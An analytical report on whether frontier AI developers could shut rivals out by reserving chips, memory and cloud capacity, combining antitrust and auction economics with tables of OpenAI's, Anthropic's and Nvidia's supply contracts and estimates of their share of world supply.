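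Krattenmaker and Salop note that a company can use its advantage to expand instead of charging more. A frontier AI developer could use it to get ahead in research, and a rise in rivals' costs that lasted a year might then matter a great deal even if customers never paid more. But the developer still needs money to lock up the supply in the meantime. If it can't raise its prices, that money has to come from investors who expect the research lead to be worth it.

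### Who would win the bidding?

A rival about to lose its supply can bid for it, but Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that a monopolist will outbid a newcomer. They were writing about patents, but their argument applies to any input a newcomer needs to enter the market.

Suppose a batch of accelerators comes up for sale, and a rival can't compete without it. If the leader buys the batch, it has the market to itself and earns 100. If the rival buys it, the leader earns 60 and the rival 25. The leader would therefore pay up to 40 for the batch, and the rival at most 25. The leader can win by paying slightly more than 25, which leaves it with about 75.

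The leader can pay more because competition reduces total profit. One seller earns 100, while two earn only 85 between them. Customers get some of the difference as lower prices, so exclusion would hurt them, but they don't bid in the auction. Krattenmaker and Salop therefore reject the idea that rivals can generally protect themselves by bidding more.

Even a rival that keeps its supply may end up worse off. In one of their examples, a large shop offers appliance makers $50 for each unit they cut from their sales to a smaller shop. The makers used to charge the smaller shop $200 per unit, but now want at least $250, because each sale to it means giving up $50 from the large shop. The smaller shop still gets its appliances but pays more for them, as the large shop wanted. A developer that outbids a leader for chips likewise gets its supply at a higher price.

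### Many batches instead of one

The leader in this example has to win the bidding only once. But chip factories deliver new accelerators every quarter, so a rival that misses one batch can bid for the next.

Suppose there are two batches, one this year and one next year, and either would be enough for the rival to compete. If the rival is still out of the market next year, the leader will pay 25 to keep it out and finish with 75. If the rival gets in this year, the leader finishes with 60. Winning this year's batch is therefore worth only 15 to the leader, because it would have to pay again next year, but it is worth 25 to the rival. The rival gets the first batch for a little over 15, and the leader fails to keep it out.

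Krishna (1993), in *Auctions with Endogenous Valuations*, showed that this effect can be strong enough for newcomers to get in at every stage except the last. The outcome depends on when the capacity arrives, how large the early batches are relative to the later ones, and how long companies spend acquiring capacity relative to the life of the industry. In AI, the later batches are much larger. At the current rate of growth, a leader that bought all the new supply in one year would face more than twice as much the next year.

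This assumes that the rival can survive until the next batch. If it would lose its best researchers and most of its customers during a year without new chips, buying up the first batch may be enough to shut it out. Newcomers are more vulnerable to this than developers that already have a million H100-equivalents.

One buyer could also end up with all the chips if each extra chip were worth more to it than the one before. Suppose two equal bidders compete for two batches, and one batch is worth 10 to either bidder while both are worth 30. Whoever gets the first will pay up to 20 for the second, while the other bidder will pay only up to 10. If instead one batch is worth 20 and both are worth 30, the holder of the first will pay only up to 10 for the second, while the other bidder will pay up to 20, so they end up with one each. Krishna (1999), in *Auctions with endogenous valuations*, found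 that accelerating payoffs, as in the first example, are enough to give one bidder all the capacity, but economies of scale alone are not.

The earlier calculations of research output suggest that compute does not have accelerating payoffs, since output never grew faster than compute, even when AI did all the work. A leader's payoffs could still accelerate if customers flocked to whichever model was slightly better. Whether one developer will buy up the market therefore seems to depend more on how customers choose between models than on chips.

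### Several leaders instead of one

In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the single leader gets the whole benefit of keeping a newcomer out. If there are several leaders, each would prefer that another pay to exclude the newcomer.

*Auctions of Licences and Market Structure* (Rodriguez, 1997) works through a standard model in which identical companies sell the same product. With a monopolist's profit set at 100, the model gives these figures.

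| Companies already in the market | Profit of each | Loss to each if one more enters | Profit of the newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 56 | 44 |
| 2 | 44 | 19 | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | 9 | 16 |

A monopolist would pay up to 56 to keep out a newcomer that can pay only 44, so it can outbid the newcomer. Two existing companies would together lose 39 if a third entered, but neither would pay more than 19 on its own, so a newcomer that can pay 25 can outbid either of them. The newcomer's advantage is larger with three existing companies. Rodriguez found that when licences are sold one after another and the market already has more than one company, newcomers buy at every stage.

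McAfee (1999), in *Four Issues in Auctions and Market Design*, reached a similar result for companies of different sizes. Unless a monopolist controls the market, a small amount of new capacity goes to the smallest company or to a newcomer. McAfee gives the example of a debate over mobile-phone frequencies in Hong Kong. Existing operators opposed an auction, though the rules would have let them bid, and companies that wanted to enter strongly favoured one. The operators may have hoped to get the frequencies by lobbying, since the government had proposed giving them the new licences. But the newcomers evidently thought they could outbid larger companies.

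Frontier AI has several leaders too. If OpenAI paid extra to keep chips away from a smaller developer, Google and Anthropic would also benefit without paying extra. The economic models assume that companies are equally good at using what they buy, but a leader may be better at it. A developer with a better AI model can earn more from the same chip, so it may outbid smaller companies for chips even if it isn't trying to exclude them.

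McAfee's result applies to small additions to capacity. In *Competition for Scarce Resources* (2007), Eső, Nocke and White model identical companies that divide all the capacity at once. The companies end up equal in size if capacity is scarce enough, but when it is more plentiful, one company buys far more than the others and leaves some of its capacity unused to keep the price of the final product high.

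A simplified example shows why. Suppose the price customers pay is 100 minus the number of units on sale. If there is capacity for 40 units, selling them all brings in 40 × 60 = 2,400, while leaving 10 idle brings in only 30 × 70 = 2,100, so nobody gains from hoarding. If there is capacity for 80, selling them all brings in only 80 × 20 = 1,600, while leaving 30 idle brings in 50 × 50 = 2,500, so it makes sense to buy up capacity and keep it off the market.

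AI compute in 2026 looks like the case with 40 units. Rents are rising even on old GPUs, so leaving an accelerator idle is expensive. A developer has good reasons to buy a lot of chips, but hardly any to leave them switched off. If the theory of Eső and colleagues applies, the danger of deliberate hoarding is greater once supply begins to catch up with demand. In their model, a little extra capacity can even reduce total output if it is just enough to make hoarding worthwhile. But the companies in the model care only about profit from the final product, and a developer trying to stay ahead in research might hoard sooner.

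### What suppliers and substitutes do to the price

In the basic example, the supplier sells to whoever offers more. A supplier that thinks ahead will also count what it loses if the rival disappears. If it expects to earn 20 from the rival's later orders, it will want at least 45 from the leader, which is the rival's bid of 25 plus the lost 20. The leader won't pay more than 40, so the rival gets the batch.

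Krattenmaker and Salop think that suppliers can often make up for lost customers elsewhere, and that a leader with enough to gain can compensate them. They are more doubtful that this works when there is only one supplier, since a monopolist often prefers to have many buyers competing for its product. Nvidia and TSMC are close to being sole suppliers, and a section below explains why they want many customers.

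When the leader has to sign several suppliers, each has a reason to hold out, because once the others have signed it can sell to the remaining developers at a much higher price. Krattenmaker and Salop expect this to make locking up supply more expensive and less complete, but in most cases not to prevent it.

Substitutes also weaken the leader's position. Suppose a rival that loses the batch can still earn 15 with older chips and more efficient software, and that this competition cuts the leader's profit from 100 to 68. Keeping the batch from the rival is now worth only 8 to the leader (68 instead of 60). The batch is worth 10 to the rival (25 instead of 15), so the rival wins it. A substitute can have this effect even if it is much worse than the new chips, as long as it keeps the rival in business.

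A leader might also do better by reselling. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that Gilbert and Newbery's result assumes nobody can transfer a patent after winning it. If companies can, a newcomer that is better at developing the technology wins the patent, and the monopolist has no reason to spend heavily to get there first. Computing power is easier to transfer than most inputs, since a developer with spare machines can sublet them if its contract allows. A rival that could earn more from the chips would be willing to pay for them. The leader would still refuse if helping the rival cost it more than the rent brought in, so subletting protects developers in other lines of business better than it protects direct competitors.

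### What happened when companies tried it

The closest precedent is Alcoa, the American aluminium company. Aluminium production needs a great deal of electricity, and Alcoa obtained promises from several power companies not to supply any other aluminium maker. *Exclusion and Antitrust*, a short article on the same theory, dates the alleged contracts to 1914. In at least some cases, Alcoa apparently bought no electricity from these companies and paid them only to refuse to supply its competitors.

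It is harder to establish whether this kept anyone out. Alcoa held its monopoly for decades, but it had started with patents on the manufacturing process and later kept expanding its factories ahead of demand. An appeals court ruled in 1945 that this expansion had helped Alcoa to keep its monopoly illegally. The government had also accused Alcoa of buying more bauxite, the ore from which aluminium comes, than it needed, but the court didn't accept that Alcoa had done so to deprive its rivals. The case shows that a company will pay to lock up an input if it can, but not how much of Alcoa's monopoly was due to doing so.

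At the start of the 20th century, a group of railway companies had firmer control over rail crossings at St. Louis. They owned the only railway bridges across the Mississippi there and could set worse terms for other railways. An outsider's only alternatives were to build a bridge or run ferries. Adding capacity would have been slow and expensive, so the owners didn't need to keep outbidding rivals. The Supreme Court ruled against the arrangement in 1912.

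Eső and colleagues give several examples of hoarding. De Beers, the company that dominated the diamond trade, bought up uncut diamonds and held them back to support the price of cut ones. In Britain, large petrol companies bought filling stations and disabled them by pouring concrete into the underground tanks. The investment bank Salomon Brothers bid for up to 94% of the US Treasury bonds offered at an auction, and prices were significantly higher afterwards.

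In all of these cases the input either kept its value, like diamonds in a vault, or was hard to replace, like a closed filling station. An accelerator in a warehouse falls further behind newer models every year, even if the current shortage has kept its rental price up. A company that wanted to copy De Beers would do better to tie up factory capacity, memory or sites with electricity than to stockpile finished chips.

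The law treats these methods very differently. In 1986, Krattenmaker and Salop knew of no American court that had condemned a company for buying goods and using them all, just because others then couldn't have them. A developer that runs every chip it buys is therefore fairly safe legally, even if its rivals are short of chips. Paying a supplier not to sell to rivals, as Alcoa did, is much riskier.

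### What a lock on AI compute would need

A buyer that met only some of the following conditions could still slow its rivals, particularly the smaller ones. It would need to meet nearly all of them to keep a serious competitor from reaching the frontier.

- It controls whichever input is scarcest, and still does after the shortage has moved, for example from memory to powered buildings.
- It takes clearly more than it would have bought for its own use, and goes on doing so until its rivals' existing contracts begin to run out.
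- Its rivals can't stay competitive with older accelerators, custom chips or more efficient software.
- Its own costs rise by less than theirs, because it signed earlier or got better terms.
- The other large developers are also short of compute, or at least too short to take over the customers and the research that the excluded company gives up.
- Its suppliers accept less than the exclusion is worth to it, after allowing for the future customers they lose.
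- Its contracts cover the larger batches that arrive later, or else the rival can't survive long enough to bid for them.
- It can go on paying until the lead brings in revenue, even if it never gains the power to raise its prices.

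## What have the leading developers reserved, and on what terms?

Most AI developers keep their supply contracts secret, so outsiders can rarely tell how much a developer has locked up. Anthropic is an exception because it had to describe its contracts to investors before selling shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 10, lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing power and related infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The $567 billion in the title of Forlini's article came from the October version of the prospectus, which left the total for purchase and lease obligations blank.

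Part of the total may never fall due. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examines the version filed a week earlier, which put the total at $895.4 billion. In that version, Anthropic said that $213.8 billion, or 24%, depended on contracts that could still be terminated or on conditions that suppliers had yet to meet, such as finding finance, buildings or permits. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of this by September 2027, so almost all of the uncertain amount would fall due after that, if at all.

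### The main agreements

Most information about the other developers' deals comes from announcements, which usually give the largest size a deal could reach. Each row below shows the terms at the date given. The rows for Meta and for OpenAI's deals with suppliers other than Nvidia are based on company announcements or press reports from the time, and the terms may have changed since.

| Buyer and supplier | Date of terms | Size and period | Money | How firm |
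|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Nvidia | Aug 2026 | About 12 GW through 2030 | Undisclosed | Existing and planned commitments together |
| OpenAI, AMD | Oct 2025 | 6 GW from late 2026 | Warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares | Agreement; warrants depend on purchases |
| OpenAI, Broadcom | Oct 2025 | 10 GW of custom chips, 2026–2029 | Undisclosed | Term sheet |
| OpenAI, Samsung and SK Hynix | Oct 2025 | Target of 900,000 memory wafers a month | Undisclosed | Letters of intent |
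| OpenAI, Oracle | Sept 2025 | 4.5 GW of cloud capacity, about five years | About $300bn | Cloud contract |
| OpenAI, Microsoft | Oct 2025 | Cloud capacity | $250bn | Purchase commitment |
| OpenAI, Amazon | Feb 2026 | Cloud capacity, about eight years | $138bn | Cloud contract |
| Anthropic, Google | Nov 2026 | Cloud capacity, April 2026 to July 2033 | At least $121.3bn | Firm minimum |
| Anthropic, Google and others | Nov 2026 | More TPU capacity, 2028–2031 | $125bn–150bn, estimated | Depends on delivery and price |
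| Anthropic, Google and Broadcom | May 2026 | 5 GW of TPUs, from 2027 | Up to $42bn of rent on credit from Broadcom | Signed agreement |
| Anthropic, Amazon | Nov 2026 | Up to 5 GW, May 2026 to April 2036 | At least $110.0bn | Firm minimum |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | Nov 2026 | Up to 1 GW at signing, Nov 2026 to June 2033 | At least $44.9bn | Firm for capacity that Microsoft delivers |
| Anthropic, SpaceX | Oct 2026 | Nvidia GPUs, into 2029 | Up to $120.5bn | Either side can leave from early 2027 |
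| Anthropic, AMD | 2026 | Up to 2 GW from 2027 | AMD may invest up to $5bn | Conditional |
| Anthropic, Lambda | Nov 2026 | Cloud capacity | $34.9bn | Ends if Lambda can't lease its building |
| Meta, AMD | Feb 2026 | 6 GW from late 2026 | Warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares | Agreement; warrants depend on purchases |
| Meta, Nvidia | Feb 2026 | Millions of GPUs over several years | Undisclosed | Partnership |

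Adding up the rows would count some chips twice. For instance, an Nvidia GPU that Oracle rents to OpenAI may count toward both Oracle's 4.5 gigawatts and Nvidia's 12.

Google and xAI matter here mainly as sellers. Google designs its own TPUs, so it needs to reserve wafers, packaging and memory more than finished chips. Elon Musk's xAI, now the SpaceXAI division of SpaceX, runs its own data centres and rents a large part of them to Anthropic.

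OpenAI's agreement with Nvidia has changed considerably since the two companies signed a letter of intent in September 2025. The letter covered at least 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, and Nvidia said it would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed it. By April 2026, press reports put the investment at up to $30 billion. The capacity had risen to 12 gigawatts by August, according to Nvidia, including 4.25 gigawatts for a single site at Portsmouth, Ohio. But Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, described the total as "existing and planned commitments", so it is unclear how much OpenAI must buy.

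OpenAI has also lowered its overall ambitions at least once. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1.4 trillion in commitments. Three months later, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030.

Anthropic's commitments have mostly grown. The Microsoft deal was worth $30 billion when the companies announced it in November 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and the minimum is now $44.9 billion. The minimum for Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between two versions of the prospectus.

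### What a cloud minimum guarantees

Anthropic has reserved computing from Google, Amazon and Microsoft under multi-year take-or-pay contracts. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that the three contracts' minimums together come to about $34 billion a year if spread evenly. Under a "true-up" in the Google and Amazon contracts, Anthropic pays the difference if it buys less than the minimum. If it had bought only $100 billion of computing from Google by July 2033, it would owe another $21.3 billion and get nothing for it, subject to some adjustments and exceptions.

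Anthropic can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. It can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. If Microsoft is a year late, Anthropic can avoid paying for the missing capacity, but it has to look for compute in a market where everyone else is short as well.

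According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. Anthropic warned investors that some of its suppliers rely on outside finance to buy chips, and that they might deliver late, deliver less or charge more if that finance became unavailable. Google, Amazon and Microsoft could also "prioritize their own compute needs", according to a passage of Anthropic's prospectus that Forlini quoted.

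These reservations therefore bind the buyer more tightly than the supplier. Google can count on $121.3 billion as long as it delivers, but Anthropic is assured only of a place in the queue and of not having to pay if the capacity never comes.

### Renting from a competitor

In May 2026, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The deal soon grew to about 325,000 GPUs at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice.

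By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had renegotiated. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared what each company had told regulators and found that the monthly payment would rise to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December. The total could reach $120.5 billion. The notice period is still 90 days, but neither side can give notice until initial periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic left as soon as the contracts allowed, it would pay roughly $20 billion from December onwards, about a sixth of the possible total.

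SpaceX's compute is expensive. Each GPU cost Anthropic about $3,850 a month, or $5.27 an hour, under the June terms. The highest price Dylan Patel had seen for an H100 on a two- or three-year lease was $2.40 an hour. The figures aren't directly comparable, because some of SpaceX's GPUs are newer and faster than the H100. But Anthropic told investors that compute on short-term commitments costs "significantly more" than comparable compute on its multi-year contracts.

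Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, just over half of its $9.9 billion compute bill. The company blamed the quarter's operating loss mainly on this spending and on a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Most of the $5.0 billion probably went to SpaceX, whose accounts show one unnamed customer paying $5.03 billion in the same quarter. Bloomberg has reported that the customer is Anthropic.

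SpaceX rented hundreds of thousands of GPUs to Anthropic even though SpaceXAI trains competing frontier models. A developer trying to keep compute from Anthropic would not have signed this deal. SpaceX presumably signed it because Anthropic could earn more from the GPUs than SpaceXAI could, as Salant's argument about resale would suggest.

But SpaceX deliberately kept a way out of the agreements. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX then told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that if the agreements ended, it could easily rent the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models.

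### Suppliers that fund their own customers

Several suppliers have bought shares in the developers that buy from them. Suppose a cloud company pays $5 billion for new shares in a developer, the developer spends it all on computing from the cloud company, and that computing costs $3 billion to provide. The cloud company has then spent $3 billion for shares priced at $5 billion. The developer has obtained compute without using its existing cash, but its earlier shareholders own a smaller part of the company. Critics call this circular financing. Kress acknowledged the phrase in August and argued that Nvidia's risk is limited because other customers could use the same equipment if a developer failed.

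Anthropic's deals with Google and Amazon tie part of the investment to computing capacity. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030, depending on Anthropic's revenue and on conditions in some of its compute contracts. Amazon put in $5 billion in April, with up to $20 billion to follow, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Zinner says $15 billion of this is available in steps of $5 billion, each requiring the companies to reach a milestone for computing capacity.

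If Anthropic received all of this, it would have $55 billion from the two companies. It has promised to buy at least $231 billion from them. The investments would cover at most 24% of that, and Anthropic has to get the rest from its customers and other investors.

The suppliers' shares in Anthropic also give them a reason to keep supplying it. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's stake was worth about $74 billion on paper when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. If Amazon held back Anthropic's chips to help its own models, it would damage an investment larger than several years of Anthropic's payments. The agreements limit the suppliers' influence by capping Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each company can waive its own cap.

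Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, offers credit instead. An Anthropic subsidiary leases TPU equipment from Broadcom and owes rent every quarter. Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of this rent with notes, which are promises to pay later, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Broadcom charges 9% interest a year and adds it to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way and left the debt for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion.

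Broadcom's credit also helps Anthropic borrow from others. Lenders provided roughly $35 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, and Epoch AI found that Broadcom had conditionally agreed to support much of this financing if Anthropic stopped paying. Much of the debt dates from early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, and a young company might have struggled to reserve that much capacity then without a supplier's backing.

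AMD has paid some customers in warrants. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, which in OpenAI's case is one cent a share. OpenAI can earn up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, as it installs more AMD chips and as AMD's share price reaches set levels. The last batch requires a share price of $600, at which all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

In effect, the warrants are a discount that AMD's other shareholders pay for. If a developer spends $20 billion on chips and receives warrants worth $4 billion, the chips cost it $16 billion. The buyer has a strong reason to take delivery, since it earns no warrants on chips it doesn't buy. But the warrants give it no claim on AMD's remaining output. In February 2026, AMD offered Meta the same number of warrants for another 6 gigawatts. AMD later agreed to supply Anthropic with up to 2 gigawatts and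 to invest up to $5 billion in the company at certain milestones, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out*.

The memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix also became Anthropic shareholders when they joined its funding round in May 2026. Anthropic (2026) said that these relationships would help it add compute reliably. The announcement gave no quantity of memory, so it is evidence only of closer ties with the three suppliers.

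### Why Anthropic went to Google and Amazon

In April 2026, days after Anthropic had announced another large TPU deal, Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang why Anthropic used so many chips from Nvidia's competitors if Nvidia's were the best value. Huang answered that Google and Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic early on, which Nvidia had not done, and that Anthropic used their compute in return (Patel, in *Jensen Huang*).

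Huang said he had assumed AI developers could raise money from venture capitalists, like other startups, and had not understood that no venture fund would invest $5–10 billion in one of them. He called this his mistake but said Nvidia probably couldn't have afforded such an investment at the time. He described Anthropic as "a unique instance, not a trend" and claimed that it accounted for all the growth in TPUs and Trainium. Nvidia has since invested in OpenAI and Anthropic.

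The account fits the early history. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and Anthropic became a major user of Trainium. The account is less convincing for 2026. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, but Anthropic then signed its largest deals yet for Google's and Amazon's chips. OpenAI ordered chips from AMD and Broadcom even though Nvidia was backing it. Early investment may explain why Anthropic learned to use other chips, but by 2026 it had other reasons to keep buying them, including the shortage and the wish not to depend on one supplier.

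Price may be another reason, though Huang played it down. He put Nvidia's profit margin at about 70% and the margin on custom chips at about 65%, and asked what a buyer really saves. On those figures, a chip that costs $30 to make sells for $100 at Nvidia's margin and $86 at the custom-chip margin. A 14% saving is worth having on a $100 billion order if the custom chip performs as well.

According to Huang's explanation, a supplier's early investment won a customer away from another chipmaker. It didn't take chips away from other developers, and it probably left them with more Nvidia GPUs than they would otherwise have had.

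### Which clauses keep rivals out?

| Clause | Whom it binds | Effect on other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum spending with a true-up (Google, Amazon) | Mainly the buyer, unless the supplier commits a serious breach | They can't have the reserved capacity, but can buy the rest |
| Right to cancel undelivered capacity (Microsoft) | Neither side, for capacity that arrives late or never | May free capacity for them |
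| 90 days' notice (SpaceX) | Both sides until early 2027, then only for the notice period | They can't use these GPUs during the lease |
| Conditions on finance, buildings or price (AMD, Nscale, Lambda) | Not fully binding until the companies meet the conditions | None until then |
| Rent payable in notes (Broadcom) | Broadcom has to accept the notes; Anthropic owes the debt | None directly |
| Investment tied to milestones or revenue (Amazon, Google) | The supplier, once the conditions hold, though Google can defer some of it | None directly |
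| Ownership caps (Amazon, Google) | The investor, unless it waives the cap | None |
| Warrants (AMD) | AMD, once the buyer reaches the milestones | None directly |

None of these clauses forbids a supplier from serving another developer. The only exclusivity Nvidia mentioned in August shuts other chipmakers out of the Portsmouth site, which may hold only Nvidia's equipment.

Google or Amazon could still have secretly promised Anthropic that they would refuse to supply OpenAI. Rijo found large parts of Anthropic's published contracts blacked out, including prices, revenue targets and units of capacity. US rules allow a company to hide only details that aren't material to investors, and such a promise would be hard to describe as immaterial. However, the main cloud contracts aren't among the documents Rijo lists, which include a chip lease and several financing agreements.

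The suppliers' behaviour is better evidence. Amazon, Microsoft and AMD each have large contracts with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Broadcom makes chips for OpenAI and leases TPUs to Anthropic, and in June it was arranging finance for both companies' chip deals, according to a news item published alongside The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*. If any developer paid these suppliers to turn away its largest rival, the suppliers did not do it.

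Without exclusivity, a developer can shut others out only by reserving so much that little is left. Krattenmaker and Salop's test then becomes a comparison of the amount reserved with total supply.

### How much of the world's supply have they reserved?

Nvidia's forecasts suggest that it could supply roughly 17 gigawatts of equipment in 2027. In November the company raised its growth outlook for fiscal 2028 to 75%, from 70% in August, as Wheatley reported. Analysts expected revenue of $411 billion for the current fiscal year, so 75% growth would bring it to about $719 billion. Data centres accounted for 93% of revenue in the quarter to October ($108 billion of $115.8 billion). The estimate assumes that this share holds and that a gigawatt of Vera Rubin equipment brings in $40 billion. On the same assumptions, the August outlook implied about 16 gigawatts. The true figure could be higher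 if Nvidia sells many older systems, which cost less per gigawatt, or lower if price increases account for much of the growth.

Counting other chips as well brings the total to about 30 gigawatts. Nvidia expects the five largest cloud companies to invest $1.3 trillion in 2027. At Huang's figure of $60 billion for a complete one-gigawatt data centre, that would pay for about 22 gigawatts, including those that run on custom chips. Nvidia also expects about half of its data-centre sales to go to customers outside these five, which would add about 8 gigawatts. The total is probably accurate only to within a third either way, since some of the $1.3 trillion will go on things other than AI and custom chips may cost less than Nvidia's.

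The table compares the reservations with total supply from 2027 to 2030. That total would be 120 gigawatts if supply stayed at 30 gigawatts a year, or 161 if supply grew by 20% a year. Anthropic's 13 gigawatts consist of 5 from Amazon, 5 from Google and Broadcom, 2 from AMD and 1 from Microsoft.

| Reservations | Gigawatts | Share if supply stays flat | Share if supply grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
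| OpenAI, Nvidia only | 12 | 10% | 7% |
| OpenAI, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom | 28 | 23% | 17% |
| Anthropic, four agreements | 13 | 11% | 8% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | 41 | 34% | 25% |

OpenAI's share is more likely overstated than understated. Its 12 gigawatts from Nvidia include equipment already in use, and its agreement with Broadcom began as a term sheet. Building 28 gigawatts at $60 billion each would also cost almost $1.7 trillion, which exceeds a budget of $600 billion, although a developer that rents spreads the cost over more years.

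Anthropic's share leaves out SpaceX, Lambda, Nscale and the extra TPU capacity for 2028–2031, because the companies haven't given all of their sizes in gigawatts. Its spending offers a check on that share. Dylan Patel estimates that four gigawatts cost about $40 billion a year, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the $451.6 billion Anthropic has committed through 2030 would pay for an average of 10 to 11 gigawatts. The extra TPU capacity could add a few more in the later years, while expensive short-term compute would bring the average down.

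On these figures, neither company has reserved enough to starve the other, Google or Meta of chips. If every OpenAI deal went ahead and supply never grew, OpenAI would take about 23% of new supply, up from an estimated 16% in 2026. Krattenmaker and Salop's rule of thumb implies that this increase would raise rivals' costs by about 5%, which would be a nuisance to a large developer. If supply grew by 20% a year, OpenAI's share would be 17%, and its rivals would hardly notice.

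Nvidia's own plans leave plenty of chips for other buyers in 2027, a year when chips will still be short and four-year averages could hide a squeeze. Kress said that the AI developers Nvidia supports financially, of which there are at least two, would account for roughly a quarter of its business. Their full share is larger because they also rent Nvidia chips without its financial help.

Amazon will install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by July 2028. The Portsmouth site is to hold about 1.5 million GPUs in 4.25 gigawatts. At that ratio, Amazon's order is equivalent to nearly 6 gigawatts over two years, or about 3 gigawatts a year. OpenAI would get about the same amount each year if its 12 gigawatts arrived evenly over four years. Huang told Patel that most of Amazon's Nvidia chips serve outside customers. Some of those customers are frontier developers, but the machines are open to others too.

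Smaller developers are more exposed to scarcity because they have no investment from a supplier and no multi-year contracts at old prices. A combined share of a quarter to a third for OpenAI and Anthropic, on top of what Google and Meta need for themselves, could make it very expensive for a new company to reach the frontier, even if nobody intends to keep it out.

Of the largest developers, SpaceX is the most able to take compute away from another, because it rents chips to Anthropic. From early 2027, it can end, on 90 days' notice, Anthropic's access to capacity worth $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with long-term capacity as it arrives, but nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments falls due after September 2027. If SpaceX gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic would have to find replacements months before much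 of the long-term capacity was ready.

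## Who has reserved the foundry and memory capacity?

OpenAI and Anthropic have reserved enormous amounts of computing power, but nearly all of it is cloud capacity or finished accelerators. Another company, usually Nvidia, has to order the wafers, memory and packaging first. Dylan Patel names Google, Amazon and AMD as the others that have secured capacity, with Google ordering through Broadcom. Of these companies, only Google also trains frontier models. A developer that wanted to lock up wafers, memory and packaging would therefore start with much less reserved capacity than its own suppliers.

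### Nvidia's $390 billion

Nvidia had about $90 billion of long-term contracts with its suppliers when Dylan Patel discussed them in the spring of 2026. The total was $279 billion in August and $390 billion in November, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). The $111 billion increase in one quarter nearly equalled Nvidia's revenue for that quarter. Most of the August total came from long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to a report by the South Korean news agency Yonhap, *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"* (정, 2026).

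Nvidia's outlook for growth and profit margins implies that its goods will cost roughly $200 billion to produce in fiscal 2028. Its $390 billion in commitments would cover about two years of production at that rate. But Kress said in November that the supply agreements run through the end of the decade, as Kerravala reported. Spread evenly over four years, the commitments come to less than $100 billion a year, about half of what Nvidia expects to need in fiscal 2028. So Nvidia doesn't seem to be overbuying, in Krattenmaker and Salop's sense. It can still leave rivals short by ordering before they do, if suppliers can't expand in time.

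Other companies would struggle to make promises on this scale. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel in April that suppliers invest to serve Nvidia because they know it can sell whatever they produce. If one AI developer cancels an order, Nvidia can ship the same accelerators to another. A developer that orders wafers for its own chip may have no other buyer for them, so the same order is riskier for the developer and the foundry.

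Huang also described "implicit" commitments, which aren't included in the $390 billion. He tells the heads of supplier companies how large he expects the market to be, and they build factories based on his forecast. This gives Nvidia more capacity than its contracts show, but the suppliers can still sell that capacity to other customers.

### What the October deals secure

An accelerator also needs other, cheaper parts and services, and a shortage of any one could leave Nvidia with wafers and memory it can't use. In October, Nvidia announced agreements with six companies that supply them. 张's *英伟达与供应链伙伴扩大产能，未来三年基板产能计划提升至2.5倍* gives the terms.

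| Supplier | Stage | What the supplier will add | Nvidia's payment | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibiden | Substrates | Triple the capacity of its plant at Ono, Japan | Prepayment of several billion dollars | From early 2028 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Substrates | More output from existing Korean plants, then upgrades and a new factory | Joint investment | Immediately, growing to 2028 |
| Unimicron | Substrates | Larger production in Taiwan | Capacity reservation, amount undisclosed | From spring 2027, full by mid-2028 |
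| Amkor | Advanced packaging | More than four times the Korean capacity for the wired layer under the dies | Undisclosed | By the end of 2028 |
| King Yuan Electronics | Testing | A new test site in the United States | $1.1 billion prepayment | Mass production from April 2027 |
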